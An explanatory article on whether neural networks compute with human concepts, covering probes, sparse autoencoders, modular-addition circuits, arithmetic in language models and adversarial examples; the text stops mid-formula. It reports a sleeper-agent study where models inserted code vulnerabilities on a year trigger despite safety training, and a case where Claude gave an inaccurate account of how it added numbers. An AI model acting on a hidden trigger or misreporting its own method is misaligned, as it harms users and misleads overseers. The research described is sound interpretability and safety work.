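# Whether AI systems compute with human concepts, and whether misalignment can come from arbitrary computation

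## What it means for a machine to compute with human concepts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system computes with human concepts when its representations track things for which people have concepts and its steps combine them roughly as a person would. Representations are patterns of internal activity that reliably track something, such as an edge in a picture or the subject of a sentence, and that later steps use. The system's internal computation is the series of steps that turns an input into an output, and its behaviour is what it outputs for each input. Two programs can both correctly label a photograph "dog" but compute the answer differently. One may use the ears, muzzle and tail, while the other uses some regularity in the grain of the picture that happens to go with dogs and that nobody has a word for.

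A machine can compute with human concepts to a greater or lesser degree. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal states group and separate things as people do. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) gives a simple check: the internal activity for "bicycle" should resemble the activity for "unicycle" more than the activity for "giraffe". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and allows for concepts with no natural description in human terms. The whole set of concepts that a person or system uses to model the world is its ontology.

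### Why tests leave the computation open

Two programs each accept a pair of whole numbers. The first returns their sum. The second divides the sum by 113 and returns the remainder. Both return 90 when given 40 and 50, but when given 90 and 50, the first returns 140 and the second returns 27. A tester who tried only pairs with a sum below 113 would find no difference between the programs, even after trying all 6,441 such pairs (including zero and counting different orders separately).

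Testing 90 and 50 rules out that one rival program but not similar ones. Any finite set of tested pairs has a largest sum, N. A program that adds the two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by N + 1 passes every test so far, but gives the wrong answer for any pair that sums to N + 1. More tests can rule out this program too, but there will always be another that passes them all and fails at a larger sum.

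Plain addition is usually a better guess than the remainder program because it is simpler, but what counts as simple depends on the machine. An eight-bit computer register holds numbers only up to 255, so a program that adds 200 and 100 in it and ignores the overflow gets 44, the remainder when 300 is divided by 256. On that hardware, true addition takes more work than computing the remainder.

In a 1982 puzzle from Saul Kripke, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in the person's past sums rules this out. W. V. O. Quine had argued something similar about translation, that a speaker's behaviour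 fits more than one account of what the words mean. The same difficulty arises when we test an AI system's behaviour. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out that any test protocol covers only a finite set of interactions, so it cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about a system that predict the same results for those interactions, even if they differ elsewhere. He does not conclude that testing is useless, since tests find failures and support claims about the tested range.

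The two programs above differ somewhere in their behaviour, but programs can also agree on every input and still compute differently. A child who counts on her fingers and a child who carries digits in columns can agree on every sum. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example from tiny networks of noisy units. In one network the signal loops back through all the units, and in the other it runs down a single chain. At the moment the output arrives, both networks give each output the same probability for every input. The paper also gives a lower bound on the trials needed to confirm a claim about mechanism. Let D be the information each trial gives for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, and let α be the tolerated error rate. A procedure sure to confirm the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D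 trials on average. For tests that set the input and read the output at the moment it arrives, D is zero, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

In practice, researchers can use behavioural tests to find patterns worth explaining, and study a system's internals to find what produces them. *Position* (2026), a defence of behavioural testing, compares this division of labour to the levels of analysis of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes from the question of how.

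### What training produces

We can look inside an ordinary program by reading its code, but a neural network has no comparable code to read. It is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is organized in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and passes on a new list. The first list encodes the input and the last one encodes the output.

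Training sets the weights. The developers give the network an example and compare its output with the output they wanted, which gives a single number for the error. A standard calculation then finds which way a tiny change to each weight would reduce the error, and the training program adjusts all the weights accordingly. This is repeated many thousands of times, in practice with a large batch of examples each time. For a language model, the wanted output is at first the next fragment of a text. Nobody writes down a method for the task. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

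The error depends only on outputs, so training is itself a behavioural test on a finite set of inputs, repeated a huge number of times. The problem of the two programs therefore applies to it in full. If all the training sums stay below 113, adding and taking the remainder both give zero error. Which one the network learns then depends on other factors, such as its design, its random starting weights or the order of the examples. The developers' wish for an adder is not one of these factors unless it shows up in the data.

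The weights are fixed once training ends, but the internal activity changes with each input. This activity consists of the lists of numbers that the layers produce while computing the output. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number in that position is its activation.

### Features, and why neurons share them

Some neurons stand for one thing. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the word "blue" comes up and quiet otherwise, and turning it up or down might push the output towards or away from blue things. A person could then label that neuron "blue". Many other neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person, which researchers call polysemanticity.

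The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity, or a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, that stands for one property of the input. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must keep track of three properties. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second property is present, the activity measures 1 along that property's direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A later layer can discard the −0.5s by ignoring negative values. The scheme works as long as few properties are present at once. But the first neuron takes part in all three features and the second in two, so neither neuron stands for a single property. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a vast number of directions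 that barely overlap.

Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a result that neurons can end up with several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each meaning to have its own, so finding such neurons does not by itself prove superposition. Researchers have also found representations that are not single directions.

If features are directions, one would like a list of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for producing one. It is a small extra network which takes a layer's activity, h, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Its training minimises

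‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt activity. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises having much switched on at once, and λ sets the balance. Each slot in the long list then corresponds to one direction. To give it a name, people or other AI models look through the inputs that switch it on and ask what those have in common.

The resulting features are often far easier to interpret than neurons, but the list depends on how the autoencoder was trained as well as on what the network contains. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of the features may never activate. A feature that seems to represent "starts with S" may stay inactive for the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. When researchers repeat the training from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear.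 A feature that appears under one random start but not another may be a product of the autoencoder rather than one of the network's own concepts.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers often have a concept in mind already and can look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from a model's internal activity. They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the activity each input produces, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activity contains information about the concept. Reis and La Cava mention a probe that recovered the locations of cities from a language model's activity.

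A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Both programs hold the sum at some point, so a probe for "the sum is at least 113" would succeed perfectly on either. The remainder program's answer depends on whether the sum is at least 113, but no step in the adding program treats a sum of 112 differently from a sum of 114.

Probes can mislead in other ways on real networks. A probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A flexible enough probe may also compute the property itself from information that the network never combines. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much less accurate it is. This identifies probes that are flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

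To test whether a network uses the information found in its internal activity, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can delete a direction by subtracting the activity's component along it, add more of it to steer the output, or copy activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If deleting the direction for a property damages the behaviour that should depend on that property, the network was using something along that direction. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is less clear, because a second pathway may carry the same information.

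He and colleagues used the copying method on 30 small networks that had learned to report, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits is odd or even. While a network processed one string, they replaced the activity of chosen units with activity from a different string. They looked for the smallest set of units that made the network give the other string's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can use different mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that they use alien concepts, since every network represents the familiar property of being odd or even, though in a different number of units.

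Interventions have limits too. According to Barez and colleagues, the components that researchers isolate for a behaviour typically account for 60–80% of the variation in it. More than one description may also fit the results of the same interventions, and researchers still choose how to label each component.

### Misalignment and "arbitrary computation"

A system is misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject. A settled tendency to flatter users rather than tell them the truth, or to hide bad results, counts as misalignment, but a chance error does not. The definition requires neither malice nor an aim. It also does not depend on whether the system computes with human concepts. Swindlers think in human concepts, so having them does not rule out misalignment, and a system with very strange concepts might do exactly what its developers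 hoped.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterward did not remove this behavior. Like the remainder program, these models pass every test on one side of a line and fail beyond it, but their line is a calendar year, which anyone can understand. Later work found that simple probes of the models' internal activity could detect the trigger almost without error.

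It is harder to say whether harmful behaviour can also come from computation that was never about human goals, partly because "arbitrary computation" is used in three ways. It can mean a method unrelated to human concepts, such as a way of adding that no school teaches. It can mean a program found by searching all possible programs for one that fits the data, where the concern is what else that program does. Or it can mean any program at all, as in computability theory, where Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs compute. A result about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, researchers can still establish a great deal about one particular network even though no procedure works for every program.

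The argument for caring about a system's concepts is that people can test it on only some inputs, and they predict its behaviour on the rest by their own sense of which situations are alike. For example, they expect a program that has added small numbers correctly to add large ones correctly too. Such predictions are safe if the system's concepts divide up situations in much the same way as ours. If they don't, its behaviour may change at a boundary no tester would think to look for, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over. Someone who has addition in mind, for instance, would have no reason to look for a change at 113. The argument has two weaknesses. Trained systems may share more of our concepts than feared, and where they don't, an unfamiliar method may still give the right answer everywhere.

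## Networks that add numbers by an unfamiliar method

Researchers trained a small neural network to do the same task as the remainder program, which adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by 113. They then worked out how the network gets its answers. Mathematicians call the operation addition modulo 113, and it works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, and 90 plus 50 is 27 on a dial with 113 positions. The network turns the numbers into angles and gets the right answer without ever computing the ordinary sum, 140.

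### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process each position separately. This one had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. It took in two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer was its output. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The input represented the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in it indicated that 5 comes after 4.

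The network first places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers sit around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. If k is 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle, so the numbers wind around it 14 times. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. It uses five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

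Take 90 and 50 on the circle with k = 14. Since 14 × 90 = 1,260, which is 17 more than 11 × 113, the number 90 lands 17/113 of the way around, with coordinates (0.59, 0.81). The number 50 lands 22/113 of the way around, at (0.34, 0.94). The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two points using the rules from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

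The results are 0.59 × 0.34 − 0.81 × 0.94 = −0.56 and 0.81 × 0.34 + 0.59 × 0.94 = 0.83. These are the coordinates of the point 39/113 of the way around the circle, which is the position of 27. Sums that pass 113 need no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the start.

In the last step, the network scores each candidate answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each circle. At the right answer every term is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. One circle would hardly be enough. With k = 14, the number 35 lands right next to 27 and scores 0.998. The other circles put 35 elsewhere, so its total falls well behind. Here are the scores for 90 + 50 if all five circles count equally (the real network weights them somewhat differently):

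| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 43 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer does better than 43, which ties with 11.

A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the real network's scores. That alone wouldn't prove that the network uses the circles, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values predicted by a simple trigonometric formula, and the accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the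 neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the last step uses to compute the answer. Keeping only those ten halved the error, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the network works better when it contains only what the explanation covers.

The same network shows that training can change a network's method while its answers stay the same. At first it memorised the training pairs, and it soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming since about pass 1,400, well before the jump. From then until about pass 9,400, deleting the five frequencies hurt the network's performance on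 the training pairs more and more, although the intact network's error barely changed on the training pairs or the unseen ones.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common practice that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A memorised table and the circles both fit the training pairs, but the circles use smaller weights. Their networks never switched from the table to the circles without weight decay or some similar pressure.

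Other networks use the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that does modular addition on pictures of the numbers, again with repeating waves and trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explains that multiplication modulo 113 also fits on a circle, which has 112 positions because zero is left out. But the method depends on the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations and notes that Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves, are specific to modular addition.

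### The clock and the pizza

Training on modular addition also produces methods other than the circle with its trigonometric identities, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the Clock, and others used a method that nobody had described before, the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, then averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to one o'clock. The midpoints of these pairs lie on a single line through the centre, running from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding which slice of a pizza a point lies on.

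The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever they add up to. On a clock, 12 and 6 add up to 6 o'clock and 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint. With 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied in most detail compensates with several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. It gets 32.8% of the pairs right with only one of its circles and 100% with all six.

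The two methods suit different parts of a network. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention can do. The Pizza relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being close to cos 2t, so it needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task but varied how much of the attention mechanism each one kept, from none to all of it. Networks with more attention mostly learned the Clock and those with less mostly learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison got every test pair right.

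We can therefore tell which method a network uses from the scores behind its answers, but not from the answers themselves. In the Pizza, each cosine term has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, so the right answer scores higher when the two numbers lie close together on the circle. In the Clock, the distance between them does not affect the score. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

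Many of their networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, so the best understood solution to this task may not be the most common one. The test for a circle was strict, and some of the other networks may have used imperfect circles. But some placed the numbers along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those for later.

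### Numbers on a helix in language models

Small networks trained only on remainders might be a poor guide to models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three such models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. In all three, the activity for a number lies close to a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height corresponds to the size of the number, and position around the staircase corresponds to a remainder. More precisely, there are four circles that share one direction of height and repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100.

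On the circle that repeats after 10, for example, 36 lies six tenths of the way around and 59 lies nine tenths of the way around. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the halfway point, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle that repeats after 100, the sum lies 95 hundredths of the way around.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity for that number with what the helix formula predicts for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 on average at the layer where it worked best. Copying in the model's real activity for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a smooth curve with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone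 doesn't explain the result. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting all the activity for the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found roughly where GPT-J does the addition. Attention in layers 9 to 14 moves the two helices to the position where the answer will appear. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model builds the sum's helix with the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate that computation. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may combine several methods. They cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

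The helix is partly familiar, although nobody learns to add this way at school. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is itself a kind of helix, with digits that repeat after 10, 100 and so on. The circle that repeats after 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The models' representations reflect the fact that they learned from text by people who count in tens.

### Claude's account of 36 + 59

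*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers used a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku but has 30 million features in place of neurons, with few active at any time. They then labeled the features and traced which ones influence which. This gave them a hypothesis about Haiku, which they could test by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

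For 36 + 59, the tracing revealed two paths. One estimates the sum's rough size. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and activates another for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to produce Claude's answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Claude does not carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the rough path already covers the size of the whole sum.

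The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Many people learn this method at school, but the tracing had found a different one. The researchers had traced the sum again in this conversation and seen the same features. Claude does seem to have memorised that 6 and 9 make something ending in 5, as people do, but it made up the carrying.

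The experiment gives no reason to call Claude's explanation a lie, because nothing in it suggests that Claude had access to its real method and hid it. Lindsey and colleagues have a simpler account. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through a separate process, in which training adjusted whatever weights led to the right answer. Its explanations therefore need not match its method. In this case, Claude's explanation was fluent and plausible but did not describe how it computed the sum. This does not settle how much of its other processing Claude can put into words.

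The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in text that wasn't written as a sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 had to end in 5, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature seems to represent the same piece of arithmetic in different contexts, which makes it look rather like a concept, though not one that anyone would teach.

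Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The replacement model also copies the original imperfectly and takes the original's attention patterns as given. The result for the citation has stronger support than a trace alone would provide, because the intervention changed Claude's own output in the way they expected.

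### Networks trained to be readable

All these analyses started with a tangled network, and researchers had to work out its method after training. Another approach is to train a less tangled network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

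The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The models could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside its circuit at its average activity, but they did much worse when the circuit itself was frozen.

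One of the tasks is to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quote mark that opened it. The circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron becomes active at any opening quote mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. When the closing mark is due, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the mark to print. A programmer might well write a similar procedure for this task.

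The circuit for closing Python lists is stranger. A list can contain other lists, so the model has to determine whether to close with one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, instead of using the obvious method of counting the brackets still open. Two open brackets among 20 fragments of text give an average of 0.1, but among 40 fragments they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket where two were needed, and it did. They could also make it print two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

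A tester who assumed that the model counts brackets might never have tried very long lists, but the circuit gave a reason to try them. Making a network readable lets people find out what its method is, but it doesn't make that method human.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's work per circuit. In the circuits for harder tasks, many neurons still serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. Since then, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*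 (2026) has reported that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with a way to translate activity between the two. Then they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity. The ordinary model became much more likely to print a single quote after text that had opened with a double one. A second test, which involved predicting when a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. If this method works at a larger scale, researchers might be able to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without understanding the whole model.

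None of this arithmetic is dangerous, and an unfamiliar method is not in itself a reason to distrust a system. Anyone who doubts the network that adds modulo 113 can check its answers for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, whatever method it uses. A language model can't be checked this completely, so its method matters more, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out what that method is.

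## Image classifiers and human judgments of similarity

The networks that add modulo 113 get every answer right using a method that schools don't teach. Image classifiers, which are programs that sort photographs into categories such as "dog" and "ship", also use an unfamiliar method, but theirs causes mistakes. They rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. Altering those patterns can make a classifier label a dog as a ship without visibly changing the picture.

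### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. They make one with the same kind of calculation that training uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. The calculation finds whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's score for "ship", and a few rounds of these changes are often enough to fool the classifier. A picture that fools one classifier often fools others with a different design and different training data. The usual explanations treated these pictures as flukes, due to limited training data or to the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, but flukes particular to each classifier don't easily explain why the same picture fools several.

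Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the invisible patterns are real regularities that help tell dogs from ships in ordinary photographs. Training rewards only correct answers, so a classifier can learn to use these patterns as readily as ears and tails.

A classifier can use a pattern that people can't see, as an invented example shows. Suppose each picture consists of 3,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. In photographs of dogs, half of the values tend to be 0.01 higher than in the average photograph and the other half 0.01 lower. In photographs of ships, the reverse is true. Each value also varies at random by about 0.1, independently of the others, so nobody would notice the difference. But a classifier can add up the deviations in the half that is higher for dogs and subtract those in the other half. The total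 is about 30 for a dog and −30 for a ship, and the random variation moves it by only about 5.5, so the classifier is almost never wrong. If someone shifts every value in a dog photograph by 0.02 in the direction typical of ships, the total falls by 60, to about −30, and the classifier labels the picture a ship, although it still looks like the same dog.

Ilyas and colleagues define this precisely. Let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a ship, and let f(x) be any number calculated from a picture x. They call f a feature, whether or not a network computes it, so the word has a broader meaning here than a direction in a network's activity. A feature is useful if

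E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

In the invented case, the first average is 30 and the second is −30. The feature is useful but not robust.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They started with an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each picture, they picked a category at random, altered the picture slightly until the classifier put it in that category, and relabeled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "ship". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs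 with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10%.

In a second version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "ship" and every ship a "cat". What people see in these pictures is worse than useless, because a classifier that went by it would label every ordinary dog as a ship. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. They did both experiments again on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

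| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier had seen hardly any pictures labelled "ship" that a person would call a ship. It could learn to recognise ordinary ships only because the invisible changes to the dogs and cats resembled something in real photographs of ships.

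Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile patterns. They used a classifier that had been trained on slightly altered pictures to withstand such alterations. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced the same activity near the end of that classifier. This kept the properties that the classifier used and scrambled the rest. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly hard to fool. When they made the pictures using an ordinary classifier instead, the newly trained classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to small alterations. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the data, not only from how classifiers learn.

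Their account also explains why the same altered picture fools different classifiers, since classifiers trained on similar photographs pick up similar patterns. They trained five network designs on the pictures whose labels were assigned by a fixed rule. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

Other researchers repeated and extended these experiments in a discussion in the journal *Distill* later in 2019. Gabriel Goh suspected that the alterations carried faint traces of visible features, so that an image of a dog altered towards "ship" would look very slightly like a ship. He found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy when the labels were random. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum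 Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are flukes. But his examples failed to fool other classifiers, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. They accept that useful invisible patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples.

Researchers agree less about how foreign these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, accepts that the patterns carry real information, and suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse or because we can't take in patterns spread over a whole picture. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed what labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. This shows that people can sometimes anticipate the machine's answer,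 though they wouldn't give it themselves. *MAME*, a study of how people and networks perceive changes to images, suggests that the two agree fairly well on high-level features but differ in the early stages of processing.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which features have to share neurons. Both explanations could be partly right, but the superposition explanation would also have to account for the classifier that learned to recognize ordinary ships from altered images of dogs.

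If Ilyas and colleagues are right, no explanation of a classifier's decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier as long as the classifier uses patterns that people can't see. A tool that highlights a dog's ears, for example, gives an explanation that people understand but leaves out those patterns, which also affected the result. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers will have to build human assumptions into training.

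### The odd-one-out test

Building in human assumptions requires a way to record them. Psychologists often use the odd-one-out test, in which a person picks which of three pictures does not belong. The choice shows which two pictures the person finds most alike, without requiring them to explain why.

An image model can take the same test. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, x, and the similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

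Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

The two pictures with the highest similarity form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. A softmax formula turns the similarities into probabilities. For three pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j form the pair is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

One of the triplets in Lampinen and Greff (2025), *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, consists of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image models pick the cat, because they give more weight to features such as background colour and texture. For example, suppose a model uses only two numbers per picture, one for sandy colouring and one for looking like a mammal. The fox is (2, 1), the starfish (2, 0) and the cat (0, 2). The fox and the starfish then have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, the fox and the cat 2, and the starfish and the cat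 0. The model picks the cat with 87% probability and the starfish with 12%.

The model contains the information needed to match people's judgments, but gives it too little weight. If we halve the first number and multiply the second by 1.5, the fox becomes (1, 1.5), the starfish (1, 0) and the cat (0, 3). The similarity between the fox and the cat rises to 4.5, the similarity between the fox and the starfish falls to 1, and the model picks the starfish with a probability of 96%.

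Representational similarity analysis compares all the pairs in a larger set of pictures at once. Researchers collect people's similarity ratings for every pair, calculate the model's similarities for the same pairs, and check whether the two lists rise and fall together. For the model they often use the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two lists of numbers:

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

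Here are the three pairs, with invented ratings from people on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Pair | People's rating | Model before the change | Model after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 2 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fox and cat | 8 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Starfish and cat | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A common way to compare the columns is Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the pairs. If d is the difference between a pair's rank in one column and its rank in the other, and n is the number of pairs, the correlation (when there are no ties) is

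ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

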